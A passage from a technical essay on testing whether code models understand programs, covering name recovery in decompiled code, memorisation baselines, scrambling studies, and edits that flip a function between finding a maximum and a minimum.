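A programmer who reads `f` can see that `min_value` is wrong, so an alternative is to ask programmers to judge the recovered name. Wainakh and colleagues showed developers a few lines of code with a name blanked out and asked which of two names fitted better. The same question would suit a recovery test well, with the model's guess and the original as the two choices. If developers choose the guess as often as the original, it is as good a name. This method doesn't require assuming that the original was the best possible name.

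Collecting human ratings takes a lot of work. Wainakh and colleagues collected at least ten ratings for each pair of names and discarded participants whose answers were far from everyone else's. Even then, in the most consistent subset of the data, the raters' agreement on similarity was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the rater instead. They gave it a decompiled function with the original variable names in place, along with the name that GenNm had predicted for each one. GPT-4 had to summarise the function, explain the original name, explain the predicted name and then give two scores from 1 to 5. One score is for context, meaning whether the name belongs to the right subject area, such as networking or graphics. The other is for semantics, meaning whether the name describes what the variable stands for. The instructions define the semantic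 scores roughly as follows:

- 5: almost exactly the same meaning as the original, or neither name has a meaningful one
- 4: a similar meaning, perhaps vague, with the overall purpose correct
- 3: no meaningful description, although the original has one
- 2: a related meaning with significant differences
- 1: an unrelated meaning

On a plain reading of this scheme, `largest` and `maxVal` should get 5, `result` 3 and `min_value` 2. This is the first score to put the four guesses in a sensible order. It also handles `timeout`, which got 5 on both questions as a guess for `wait_secs`. The guess `variance` for `sigma` got 4 for context but only 2 for semantics. Both are statistical terms, but sigma usually stands for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

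How good a system looks depends heavily on the choice of score. GPT-4 rated 1,632 of GenNm's names on context and semantics, and more than half got at least 4 on both. On the full test set from which Xu and colleagues drew that sample, GenNm's average precision for matching words was 35.8 per cent. GenNm did better on context than on semantics, so its names fit the right subject area more often than they described the variable exactly. Averaging the two ratings would hide this difference, and the semantic rating is the relevant one for a test of understanding.

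Xu and colleagues do not compare GPT-4's ratings with ratings by people, so it is unclear how far to trust them. They rely on an earlier study in which GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's better than automatic scores did, but that study was about written summaries of decompiled code, and GPT-4 may still be unreliable when rating a single name. The printed instructions are also inconsistent. They introduce the semantic question with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst, then define the scores the other way round. The published examples suggest that GPT-4 followed the definitions, but do not show whether it always did. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which uses a model with written criteria to judge how readable decompiled code is, is more cautious and does not claim that its scale is validated.

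Another problem with using the scheme in a recovery test is that the rater compares the guess with the original name. If the programmer had called the variable `hottest`, the guess `largest` would probably get 3 for context because it leaves out the subject that the original refers to, even though the code gives no hint of that subject. It would be fairer to show the rater only the code and the guess, and ask whether the name describes the variable accurately. Before using the scores, the experimenter should have a few programmers rate a sample of the same names without knowing where each came from, and include some names with the opposite meaning, such as `min_value`, to see whether the model detects them.

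### Wrong names beside correct descriptions

Even a perfect rating of the name would not fully measure whether a model understands the program, because a model can give a variable the wrong name while describing it correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to rewrite obfuscated JavaScript, which contained some misleading names, as readable code. In 15 of 17 scored runs, the model kept at least one wrong name in the code while correctly describing the operation in a comment or in the surrounding text. For instance, it kept the name `attraction` for a number that sets how strongly points push each other apart, next to a comment that correctly described it as the repulsion strength.

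The comment makes it unlikely that the model had confused pushing with pulling, though anyone scoring only the names would conclude that it had. The model's choice of names also depended on the task. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked it to write a fresh implementation of the same program instead of deobfuscating the code, the wrong names appeared in one of five runs. They stayed in all 12 runs that tested either the plain deobfuscation request or added instructions such as checking each name against the mathematics. One possible explanation that Guzmán Lorenzo considers is that the model treated deobfuscation as something like translation and carried over the names as part of the text, which would be a reasonable way to restore someone else's code.

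The evidence is narrow. The study used two programs, a simulation of forces between points and a path-finding algorithm, and all 17 scored runs came from the first. Guzmán Lorenzo designed the material and judged the descriptions alone, knowing which names were wrong. The 17 runs also include only cases where a wrong name had survived, so they can't be used to estimate how often wrong names occur. And the model had misleading names to copy, whereas in a recovery test it sees only a placeholder. The rate of 15 in 17 therefore shouldn't be applied to recovery tests. The finding that a wrong name and a correct description can appear in the same answer does carry over, and a handful of clear cases is enough to establish it.

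A good recovery test should therefore also include a question about what the variable does. For `f`, the experimenter could ask what `VAR_1` holds when the function returns and what makes it change during the loop. The correct answer is that it holds the largest element and changes whenever the loop reaches a larger one. The experimenter should ask this in a separate conversation, so that the model doesn't just explain the name it has already given, and should report the two scores separately. A correct description, like a correct name, can still come from a familiar pattern, but it is much easier to mark because it is true or false of the code however the model words it. For example, a model that answers `min_value` has misread the comparison if it describes the variable as the smallest element, but has only chosen the wrong word if it describes the largest.

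## Measuring how much surface patterns and memory explain

A recovery score means little unless we know how well a system would do without working out what any variable does. Experimenters can estimate this with a series of increasingly strong baselines.

### Baselines that ignore what the code does

The weakest baseline gives every variable the most frequent name in the training data. Xu and colleagues collected about 3.4 million variables from decompiled programs, and the most frequent name appears about 50,000 times, so this baseline would be right roughly 1.5 per cent of the time. Trained models also rely on frequency. When Xu and colleagues tested VarBERT, Pal and colleagues' model, its precision fell from 31.8 per cent to 13.5 per cent on names that were rare in the training data. We would expect some drop even if the model did not rely on frequency, because rare names tend to be specific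 ones, such as `ip_hdrlen`, that are hard for anyone to guess.

A better baseline uses the tokens next to each gap. For `f`, it would count which names fill the gaps in `if x > ___: ___ = x` elsewhere, and would probably predict `max`. Lacomis and colleagues report that an earlier n-gram system for decompiled C, built by some of them, recovered 12.7 per cent of names exactly. That system's training data paired many variables with the wrong names, so one trained on cleaner data might do better.

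Neural models pick up the same kind of association. In one function, VarBERT predicted `buffer` for a variable the programmer had named `packet`. The code passed the variable to `memset`, a library function that fills a block of memory with one value. Xu and colleagues found `buffer` in that position more than 500 times in the training data, and `packet` only 25 times. Across a larger set of variables, the model predicted `buffer` for 19 of the 719 passed to `memset` in this way, or 2.6 per cent, and for 0.14 per cent of the others. The association is strong, but it determines the name in only a small share of cases. It also doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut, since a programmer who understood the code might well call such a block of memory a buffer.

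A retrieval baseline searches the training data for the most similar function and copies the names from the corresponding places. If the training data contains a version of `f` with `largest` in place of `v`, the baseline predicts `largest`. It does very well on code that programmers have copied from one another.

The last baseline uses the same neural network as the recovery test but hides random tokens, such as brackets, operators and keywords, instead of names. If models that are better at naming are also better at filling random gaps by the same margin, the naming score may reflect only a general familiarity with how code reads. Pal and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they ran a related experiment. VarBERT recovered 39.83 per cent of names when they trained it on decompiled code alone. It recovered 50.04 per cent when they first trained it to fill random gaps in ordinary source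 code, and 54.43 per cent when they then also trained it to recover names in source code. Filling random gaps therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the gain from the earlier training. This suggests that general familiarity with code helps with naming, but some of the random gaps were themselves names, and restoring an operator such as `>` can require following the code, so this baseline does not fully exclude semantics.

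### Functions that appear in both training and test data

DIRE's headline result in 2019 was that it recovered 74.3 per cent of variable names in decompiled C exactly. Lacomis and colleagues had put each binary, or compiled file, in either the training data or the test data, but the same function can occur in many binaries. They also reported two separate scores. DIRE recovered 85.5 per cent of names in functions whose entire body also appeared in the training data, and 35.3 per cent in the rest. For these to average 74.3 per cent, about 78 per cent of the tested variables must have been in functions that the model had already seen:

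0.777 × 85.5 + 0.223 × 35.3 ≈ 74.3

About nine in ten of DIRE's correct answers therefore came from functions that a retrieval baseline could have looked up.

Pal and colleagues later counted the shared functions and found that they made up 79.9 per cent of the test set. Much of the duplication comes from how people use GitHub, which supplied the code. In the project list behind a similar dataset, 379 users had a repository called "linux", probably copies of the same project. Lacomis and colleagues had tried to remove identical binaries by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. But the binaries also recorded the folder where the source code had been stored, so two copies of the same program could have different hashes.

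An experiment with less training data shows that a model can do well on repeated functions without learning much. Trained on 1 per cent of the data, DIRE still recovered 40.0 per cent of names in functions that appear in the full training set, presumably because the most widely copied ones turn up even in a small sample. It recovered 5.3 per cent of names in the other functions, compared with 35.3 per cent when trained on all the data.

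Lacomis and colleagues argue that keeping functions that appear in both the training and test sets is realistic, because analysts often study programs that contain well-known libraries. Pal and colleagues reply that analysts can already identify known library functions by their signatures, without a neural network. Either view is defensible when evaluating a tool. For a test of understanding, only the 35.3 per cent accuracy on functions absent from the training set matters much, and even that may overstate how much DIRE understood. DIRE could see the function's own name, such as `file_mmap` in one published example, and its design linked that name directly to every variable.

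DIRE also had access to the program's syntax tree, which records how expressions and statements fit together, but this added little. The full system recovered 35.3 per cent of names in unseen functions, while a version given only the text of the code recovered 33.5 per cent. Structure may still matter for naming, because the text-only version could have learned something about it from the order of the tokens.

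Banerjee and colleagues trained their masked language model on the same data and reported up to 84.15 per cent on functions outside the training data. DIRE's 74.3 per cent was not limited to such functions. Banerjee's model scored 86.36 per cent overall, and two other results make so small a difference hard to believe. On the validation data, another held-out portion of the same collection, the model scored 74.7 per cent on functions outside the training set. When Pal and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested the redesigned VarBERT on DIRE's data without the overlap, it scored 61.49 per cent. This later figure is safer to use.

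DIRTY, a system that followed DIRE and also predicts types, shows the same pattern. On its own dataset, where 65.5 per cent of test functions were also in the training set, it recovered 66.4 per cent of names overall and 36.9 per cent in unseen functions. Its evaluation also counted an answer as correct when DIRTY returned the placeholder name, such as `v2`, of a variable that the decompiler had invented. On a new dataset built by Pal and colleagues, DIRTY appeared to recover 38.00 per cent of names, but this fell to 18.55 per cent when they removed the copied placeholders, which had therefore accounted for about half of its apparent accuracy.

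### Near-duplicates and shared projects

Removing identical functions still leaves near-duplicates that a model could copy. Pal and colleagues deleted all exact duplicates from their dataset, yet Xu and colleagues found 15,363 functions named `allocate` in it. Two of these reserve a block of memory in the same way, except that one reserves ten more units. A model that has seen one of them can name the variables in the other by recalling the first.

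Xu and colleagues scored how similar each test function was to the training functions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and removed test functions that scored above 90. They also put all functions from the same program in the same set, either training or test. A decompiler often names a global variable (one that every function in a program can use) after its address, as in `qword_409abc`. If functions from the same program are in both sets, a model can learn during training that this address means `message` and repeat the name in the test.

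Even after these removals, some test programs came from the same projects as some training programs. The table gives the word-level precision of VarBERT and GenNm, counting synonyms as matches.

| Test functions | VarBERT | GenNm |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of training functions | 44.4% | 56.1% |
| No near-duplicates, project seen in training | 32.5% | 44.7% |
| No near-duplicates, new project | 20.9% | 29.5% |

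Both models lose about half of their precision between the top row and the bottom. The middle row probably includes a good deal of project vocabulary, since people who work on the same software tend to share naming habits. Pal and colleagues saw a similar effect with exact matching. On optimised code (code the compiler has rearranged to run faster) from the decompiler IDA, VarBERT's score fell from 54.43 to 42.40 per cent when no program appeared in both the training and test data. On Ghidra's output it fell from 54.49 to 40.49 per cent.

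The right threshold for a near-duplicate is debatable. Pal and colleagues tried an automatic detector and rejected it because it removed functions that differed only by a symbol such as `*` or `&`, which can change what C code does. Their concern is reasonable, since a strict filter would also treat `f` and a copy with `<` in place of `>` as the same function, although one returns the largest element and the other the smallest. But experimenters who want such pairs can create them on purpose. In randomly collected code, most near-duplicates probably just make the test easier, so the stricter filter seems better for the main score.

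Won, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the lowest recent scores in *REBENCH*, a benchmark for recovering names and types from compiled programs. They removed duplicates by comparing the code itself, dropped functions of fewer than ten lines, and gave credit for synonyms. Five of the seven models had an F1 above 0.1 for variable names on unoptimised code for ordinary 64-bit PC processors, but all seven scored around 0.05 on optimised code.

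The whole difference between these scores and VarBERT's can't be attributed to memorisation, because Won and colleagues replaced the names of library functions as well as those of variables. A model sees `FUNC2` where the program calls `printf`, and so loses legitimate evidence about what the code does. The models were also small, with 13 to 15 billion parameters, and date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

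A benchmark built from public software also cannot rule out memorisation by a large language model. Filtering keeps test functions out of the data that researchers use for their own training, but the model may have been trained on the same functions years earlier. VarBERT was first trained on source code from packages for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Pal and colleagues checked for overlap with their decompiled test functions by looking for the same function name in a package of the same name. They found matches for 2.54 per cent and dismissed them because the text differed so much. But the source code contains the original variable names, so a model trained on it could have memorised them however different the decompiled version looks. Outsiders cannot run this check on commercial models because they do not have the training data.

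### New functions with scrambled variables

The simplest way to keep test code out of a model's training data is to write it after the model is trained. Muhammad Asjad did this in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. Asjad fixed the analysis plan, then wrote 20 small C functions and kept them unpublished until the study came out. The study compared these with 25 textbook functions of similar difficulty, which models have plausibly seen. Asjad compiled all 45 functions, removed the names, and ran the results through Ghidra. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then rewrote Ghidra's output with descriptive names, types and comments.

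The central experiment repeated this with altered versions of the same Ghidra output. One version used consistent renaming to shuffle Ghidra's names among the variables, so that `iVar1` might become `param_2` throughout. This makes the hints in Ghidra's prefixes useless but leaves the program's behaviour alone. In the other version, a script replaced every occurrence separately with a name drawn at random from those in the function. Applied to the variables of the fully masked `f`, such scrambling might produce:

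```python
def FUNC_0(VAR_2):
    VAR_0 = VAR_1[0]
    for VAR_1 in VAR_2:
        if VAR_0 > VAR_2: VAR_1 = VAR_0
    return VAR_0
```

The code still has a loop, a comparison and an assignment, but nobody can follow a value through it. The variable the loop updates is no longer the one the function returns.

Scrambling leaves some co-reference intact by chance, so its effect needs measuring. The original `f` contains 12 pairs of occurrences that refer to the same variable, and only three of these pairs still share a name in the scrambled version. With k names to draw from, any two occurrences receive the same name with probability 1/k, so with three names, the expected number of pairs that still share a name is four.

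Asjad ran this count on a first set of C functions. After scrambling, 28.4 per cent of the pairs survived, compared with 32.4 per cent expected by chance. Consistent renaming necessarily preserved all of them. In the functions Asjad added later, about 19 per cent of the pairs survived scrambling, compared with 15 to 18 per cent expected by chance.

The check was useful within the study itself. An early version of the experiment used only consistent renaming, and a full draft of the paper reported the outcome as evidence about data flow (the route a value takes from where the code sets it to where the code uses it), even though the renaming had left every such route in place. Asjad also tried swapping names only within the same Ghidra prefix to keep the type information, but the functions had so few variables that 78.4 per cent of the pairs survived. The version that cut co-reference therefore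 removed type information as well. To separate the two effects, Asjad used the consistently renamed version, which also lacks type information.

#### A chance level matched to the model

The study scored names by embedding similarity, which is above zero for almost any pair of names. Pairs of original names from unrelated functions averaged about 0.31. A score of 0.31 for a model's names might therefore seem no better than chance, as an earlier draft concluded.

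The comparison was wrong because the model chooses different kinds of names from the programmer. It tends to write longer, compound names such as `running_total`, and these get lower similarity scores even when they are accurate. A matched chance level uses the model's own names. It pairs the names the model gave in one function with the original names from other functions and averages the similarity s over many such pairs:

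chance = average of s(guess in function i, original in function j), with i ≠ j

The signal is the average similarity for the correct pairings minus the average for shuffled pairings of predictions and functions. If the model tended to answer `count` and `result` for every function, that habit would raise both averages equally and cancel out. Any recovery test can use the same method. With exact match, the shuffled average can never be higher than the score for always giving the most frequent name, so it is useful to report both baselines.

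Asjad later ran the whole experiment again with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model. The results for the unaltered Ghidra output were:

| Functions | Model | Similarity | Matched chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.309 | 0.237 | +0.072 |
| New | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.328 | 0.223 | +0.105 |
| Textbook | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.367 | 0.257 | +0.110 |
| Textbook | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.392 | 0.255 | +0.137 |

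These differences are larger than they look on a scale that runs to 1, because even acceptable synonyms for the original names, such as `counter` for `count`, averaged only about 0.43. On the new functions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored about a third of the way from chance to that level, so the models did recover something from code they could not have memorised.

Both models did better on the textbook functions than on the new ones, as one would expect if memory helps. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement over Ghidra's own names was 53 per cent as large on the new functions as on the textbook ones. The two statistical tests that Asjad chose in advance gave p-values of about 0.08, so the study does not settle whether memory helps. Asjad also wrote the new functions knowing the hypothesis, and might have unintentionally made their names harder to guess.

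#### What changed when data flow was gone

Destroying the data flow made almost no difference to the names. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* reports in its abstract and conclusion that data flow contributed +0.001 for the new functions (95 per cent confidence interval −0.026 to +0.026). Its results table for all 20 functions instead lists −0.020 (−0.049 to +0.008), where a negative figure means the model's names were slightly better after scrambling. This discrepancy is a flaw, but both intervals include zero, so the conclusion is the same. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave −0.002 on the same functions.

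One of the new functions adds up a series of values. Its programmer had named the variables `values`, `count`, `total` and `index`. Given Ghidra's intact output, Claude Sonnet 5 left the first two as `param_1` and `param_2` and named the others `running_sum` and `index`. Given the scrambled output, it answered `arr`, `count`, `result` and `i`, which are good names even though it could not trace the function's values. Asjad notes that a fixed rule selected this example and that it came out better than most.

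The experiment therefore shows that a model can name variables better than chance, in code it has never seen, without following values from one line to the next. The model might still trace values in intact code and use other clues in scrambled code, with about equal success.

Those other clues are substantial, because scrambling left every operator, comparison, constant and function call in place, along with the shape of each loop and branch. A model could answer `count` because something in the code goes up by one, without knowing what. In a textbook function that counts the vowels in a string, Claude Sonnet 5 still produced `vowel_count` after scrambling, presumably because the code compared characters with particular letters. Asjad accepts that the study cannot rule out this explanation.

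The most likely explanation seems to be that the model infers names from a function's operations and control structure without needing to work out how they fit together. The study describes what survives scrambling as the model's prior, the names it would expect in any case. But names unrelated to the function would score at the matched chance level. Since scrambling barely changed the scores, the scrambled code must still have contained information about the particular function, most obviously in its operations and control structure. The result would then be a larger version of the link between `.pop(0)` and `queue`, in which the model uses evidence relevant to what the program does.

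Scores on the scrambled code are harder to interpret because scrambling also changes the lines that declare the variables, so the variables in the altered code no longer correspond to the original ones. The study matched guesses to original names by order of declaration. A model could therefore score well by listing plausible names in the usual order, with the array first and its length second, even if none of the names suited the variables they were given to.

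#### How small an effect the study could see

Asjad claims only that the study would have detected a contribution from data flow of 0.056 or more. That is a weak guarantee because Claude Sonnet 5's entire recovery above chance on the new functions was 0.072, so data flow could have contributed more than half of it without being reliably detected. The narrower interval from −0.026 to +0.026 would limit the contribution to a little over a third of the recovery. But when Asjad repeated the experiment on the new functions with identical inputs, the detection bound rose from 0.039 to 0.056, which is a good reason not to trust a narrow range from one run.

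A small sample had already given one misleading result. Removing Ghidra's type prefixes seemed to lower the naming score by 0.054 (p = 0.021) with 12 textbook functions, but the effect was −0.005 with all 25. Gemini 3.6 Flash also showed no detectable effect of type prefixes, data flow or both together, on either set of functions. This makes it less likely that the main result is specific to one model, but Gemini's intervals were wider, so its results don't lower the detection bound.

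The functions were also short, and both models answered without reasoning first. Asjad switched reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 5 and set it to the lowest level for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which used none. A model that works through the code before answering has more chance to trace values, and might lose more accuracy when scrambling makes that impossible. The test should be repeated before the result is extended to such models, or to long functions where the operations alone leave many names possible.

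The study lacks a condition that changes the operations while keeping the variables' names and co-reference intact. If a model infers names from the operations, its answers should change in that condition, even though scrambling did not change them. Replacing `>` with `<` in `f` would be enough to make `largest` the wrong answer.

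## Editing the program to see whether the name follows its behaviour

If we change `>` to `<` in `f`, a model that names the variable by working out what the code does should switch from `largest` to `smallest`. A model that matches the code to a familiar pattern may well stay with `largest`, because the two versions differ by only one character.

The opposite kind of edit changes a lot of the text but none of the behaviour. For example, if the `for` loop were rewritten as a `while` loop with a counter, `largest` would still be the right name. An experimenter needs both kinds of edit, because a model can pass every meaning-preserving test by never changing its answer, and every meaning-changing test by switching between two names whenever anything changes. Only a model that responds to behaviour should do well on both, and the combined test is hardest to pass any other way when the meaning-changing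 edit is the smaller of the two.

Older systems could fail on very small edits that preserved a program's meaning. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) gives an example from code2vec, a system that predicts a Java method's name from its body. Code2vec correctly predicted `compareTo` when one of the method's variables was named `other`, but predicted `getCount` when the same variable was named `var0`.

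An edit can easily fail to do what was intended, so the edited programs need checking. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) presents a benchmark with seven types of edit, each in a version that preserves behaviour and a version that changes it. The benchmark keeps a preserving edit only if the edited program still passes all the tests for the original problem, and a changing edit only if at least one test fails. For `f`, running both versions on the list 3, 7, 5 is enough, since one returns 7 and the other 3, but a list with one element would not distinguish them.

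### Eight versions of one function

A single pair of edits leaves a simple way to cheat. A model could look only at the operator and answer `largest` for `>` and `smallest` for `<`. To block this, the experimenter can vary three things about `f`: the comparison operator, the order of the two variables around it, and the branch that holds the assignment. Writing out both branches every time keeps the text as similar as possible. With the names masked, the original looks like this:

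```python
def FUNC_0(VAR_0):
    VAR_1 = VAR_0[0]
    for VAR_2 in VAR_0:
        if VAR_2 > VAR_1: VAR_1 = VAR_2
        else: pass
    return VAR_1
```

Moving the assignment to the "else" branch means swapping `VAR_1 = VAR_2` and `pass`. The three choices give eight versions. The table uses `x` and `v` instead of the placeholders for readability.

| Version | Comparison | Branch with `v = x` | `v` takes the value of `x` when | Result for 3, 7, 5 | Right name |
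|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x > v` | then | `x` is larger | 7 | `largest` |
| 2 | `x < v` | then | `x` is smaller | 3 | `smallest` |
| 3 | `v > x` | then | `x` is smaller | 3 | `smallest` |
| 4 | `v < x` | then | `x` is larger | 7 | `largest` |
| 5 | `x > v` | else | `x` is not larger | 3 | `smallest` |
| 6 | `x < v` | else | `x` is not smaller | 7 | `largest` |
| 7 | `v > x` | else | `x` is not smaller | 7 | `largest` |
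| 8 | `v < x` | else | `x` is not larger | 3 | `smallest` |

(In the last four versions `v` also takes the value of an equal element, which makes no difference to the result.)

Any single change to version 1 turns the maximum into a minimum, any two changes restore the maximum, and all three give a minimum. So a guesser that ignores one of the three choices gets exactly half the answers right. For example, a guesser that ignores the branch gives the same name to versions 1 and 5, which differ only in the branch, and that name is right for only one of them. The same holds for versions 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8.

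A guesser that uses all three choices but adds them up as separate clues, as JSNice did, can do somewhat better. If each choice adds a fixed number of points for one name or the other, the best set of points gets six of the eight versions right. To get seven or eight, the guesser has to let the effect of one choice depend on the others, as it does when the code runs.

The variable's role does not distinguish the eight versions, because `v` keeps the best value so far in all of them. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of role-changing edits in models' internal activations, and it also notes that minimum and maximum computations can share a role.

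#### Scoring the choice between two names

If the model may answer freely, it may well call the variable `best` or `result`, which suits all eight versions and reveals nothing. It is better to make it choose between `largest` and `smallest`. Where the experimenter can see the probabilities the model gives to each name, the score for one version is

d = log p(`largest` | code) − log p(`smallest` | code)

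The model's choice is `largest` if d is above zero and `smallest` if it is below. If a name consists of several tokens, its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of those tokens. If a chat model's probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can ask it to pick one of the two names, reversing their order half the time in case it favours whichever comes first.

Recording the size of d is also useful, because a count of right answers doesn't distinguish a model that reacts too weakly to the edit from one that doesn't react at all. Suppose a model gives `largest` a probability of 0.30 and `smallest` 0.05 for version 1, and 0.20 and 0.10 for version 2. It chooses `largest` both times, so it gets version 2 wrong. But d falls from 1.79 to 0.69, which means the edit shifted the probabilities in the right direction, though not enough to make `smallest` more probable than `largest`.

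Someone who flips a coin for each version has a (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, chance of getting all eight right, and a 9 in 256 chance, about 3.5 per cent, of getting at least seven. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation of a perfect score even with one function, but it would be sensible to repeat the test with others, such as functions that find the longest word or the earliest date. Adding another two-way choice, such as whether `not` stands before the comparison, doubles the number of versions to 16 and cuts the chance of a perfect score by luck to 1 in 65,536.

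### Swapped branches with the operator hidden

Two of these three choices also appear in an early experiment. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) rewrote Java functions without changing their behaviour and asked models to fill in a missing comparison operator (`==`, `!=`, `<`, `>`, `<=` or `>=`) in both the original and the rewritten code. The models never had to supply a name.

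In a "block swap", Ahmed and colleagues exchanged the "then" and "else" branches, so the condition had to become its opposite. In one example, the function `isEqual` returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise. After the swap, it has to return false if `a != b` and true otherwise. In an "operand swap", they exchanged the two sides of the comparison, so `low <= high` had to become `high >= low`.

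Hiding operators makes scoring much simpler than hiding variable names, because a program's behaviour never determines what a variable must be called. Once the intended behaviour is fixed, generally only one of the six operators will produce it, so exact match is a fair measure.

But hiding an operator also hides part of the behaviour. Without the `>` in the masked `f`, a reader could not tell whether the function finds a maximum or a minimum. In `isEqual`, the function's name helps to identify the hidden operator. Ahmed and colleagues' models therefore had to guess what the programmer meant the code to do, partly from the names, whereas in a recovery test the model sees the behaviour and has to supply the name. Their experiment is evidence about whether models connect the parts of a conditional statement, and only indirect evidence about naming.

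Two of the tested models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, were trained on code, and the third, RoBERTa, was trained on English text. GraphCodeBERT's training also included a simplified record of how values pass between variables. None of the models was trained further for the task. The last column gives the share of cases in which a model filled the gap correctly in both versions of the same code.

| Edit | Model | Original | Edited | Both |
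|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | RoBERTa | 48.12% | 29.01% | 1.88% |
| Block swap | CodeBERT | 84.64% | 63.65% | 59.04% |
| Block swap | GraphCodeBERT | 87.97% | 68.34% | 65.19% |
| Operand swap | RoBERTa | 52.57% | 12.95% | 10.40% |
| Operand swap | CodeBERT | 93.47% | 87.97% | 86.83% |
| Operand swap | GraphCodeBERT | 95.32% | 92.14% | 90.66% |

The most informative result is that GraphCodeBERT chose the right operator both before and after a block swap in 65.19 per cent of cases. A block swap always changes the right operator, so a model that repeats its first answer can never get both versions right. RoBERTa seems to have almost always repeated its answer, since it got a fair number of each version right but both in fewer than one case in fifty. When Ahmed and colleagues simulated guessing the operators at random according to how common they are, accuracy never exceeded 38 per cent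 in 1,000 runs.

The 90.66 per cent for operand swaps is less impressive than it looks, because most of the cases did not require a new answer. Exchanging the sides of `a == b` gives `b == a`, with the same operator, and `==` and `!=` make up about 84 per cent of the operand-swap cases, according to Ahmed and colleagues' counts for each operator. For the other four operators, where the direction matters, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from about 84 per cent on the original code to 59 per cent after the swap.

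The model did even worse on those four operators in block swaps, where its accuracy fell from about 58 per cent to 23 per cent. Always answering `<=` would have scored 40 per cent on the same swapped cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model was unsure whether to include equality, and answered `>` where `>=` was right. That would be a fairly minor mistake, since the direction is correct. But keeping the original `<` would also have been marked wrong, and the published counts do not separate the two errors. These operators also decide whether `f` finds a maximum or a minimum, so the experiment gives little reason to think that GraphCodeBERT would have passed the eight-version test.

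### Whether local patterns would be enough

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a robust representation of what code computes, not only of its form. They argue that the rewritten code was less familiar than the original, so a model that relied on familiar wording should have failed on it.

The problem is that both versions of a conditional statement can be familiar. One of their examples contains a variable `ctx`. If `ctx` is `null`, meaning that it refers to nothing, the function creates a new object for it, and otherwise it calls `ctx.enter()`. The reversed version calls `ctx.enter()` if `ctx != null` and creates the object otherwise. Java programmers write both forms constantly. A model could learn that `!= null` tends to come just before a use of the variable and `== null` just before the creation of something new, and so get both versions right from the few words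 after the gap.

Some of their other results help show how much such patterns could explain. When GraphCodeBERT saw only ten tokens on each side of the gap, it still got both versions right in 78.08 per cent of operand swaps, so local wording accounts for most of that result. For block swaps, it got both versions right in 31.35 per cent of cases with ten tokens on each side, 58.34 per cent with fifty, and 65.19 per cent with the whole function. About half of the block-swap score therefore depended on code more than ten tokens away. This would be expected if the model had to compare two branches, but a longer stretch of code also contains more patterns to match.

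To check how far the score depended on variable names, they also replaced the names of local variables with `var1`, `var2` and so on. The share of correct pairs fell by half a point for block swaps, to 64.64 per cent, and by about four points for operand swaps, so the model did not need particular variable names. The renaming does not affect the pattern with `null`, which works for a variable of any name, and it left the functions' names unchanged.

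A third check moved the comparison away from the branches. Ahmed and colleagues stored its result in a new variable and had the `if` statement test that variable, as in this Python equivalent:

```python
condition = x > v
if condition: v = x
```

When the masked name and the branch were no longer next to each other, GraphCodeBERT's share of correct pairs on block swaps fell from 65.19 to 52.52 per cent, a loss of about a fifth of its successes. The successes that remained are probably the study's best evidence that the model had learned more than which words follow which operators.

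Finally, they searched the training data for the exact conditions in the test. In 55 per cent of the block-swap cases, neither the original condition nor the rewritten one appeared there, and GraphCodeBERT got both versions right in 53.11 per cent of these. Where both conditions did appear, the figure was 84.98 per cent. The model did not need to have seen a condition before, but familiarity made a large difference. Even an unseen condition could closely resemble ones in the training data. For example, `var7 != null` might never have occurred there, but the data could still contain thousands of other variables compared with `null`.

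Ahmed and colleagues also took a measurement inside the models. They compared each original function with two rewritten versions, one with the blocks swapped correctly and one with the blocks swapped but the operator unchanged, which broke the program. The broken version shares more text with the original, yet the models' internal summary of the correct version was closer to the original's, by about 16 per cent for GraphCodeBERT and 28 per cent for CodeBERT. This is consistent with the models having captured behaviour, but also with a simpler explanation. The broken version often makes no sense, and the models may have detected that it was odd. For example, programmers rarely write code that calls `ctx.enter()` only when `ctx` is `null`.

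On balance, the models had learned how conditions and branches go together, as well as how often each operator appears. Concluding from this that they had learned the programs' semantics seems unjustified, especially given the results for `<` and `>`.

The eight-version test faces a milder form of the same objection. Versions 1 to 4 each put the comparison and the assignment on one line, and all four lines could have been common enough in the training data for a model to have learned the usual name for each. The "else" versions are much rarer in real code, so they are the better test, and the experimenter should report them separately. Storing the comparison in a masked variable several lines earlier, as Ahmed and colleagues did, would make it even harder for a model to get the name from a familiar line.

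### Edits that change the right continuation

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, used a similar edit to test ten larger models that write code from left to right, including versions of Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2. They took correct solutions to programming problems, made an edited copy of each, cut off the end of both versions and asked a model to finish them. They then ran each completed program against the problem's tests to check whether the model had finished it correctly.

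Their "if-else flip" is a block swap in which the code is cut off just after the condition. The model sees either the original condition or its opposite and has to write the branches, in reverse order if the condition is flipped.

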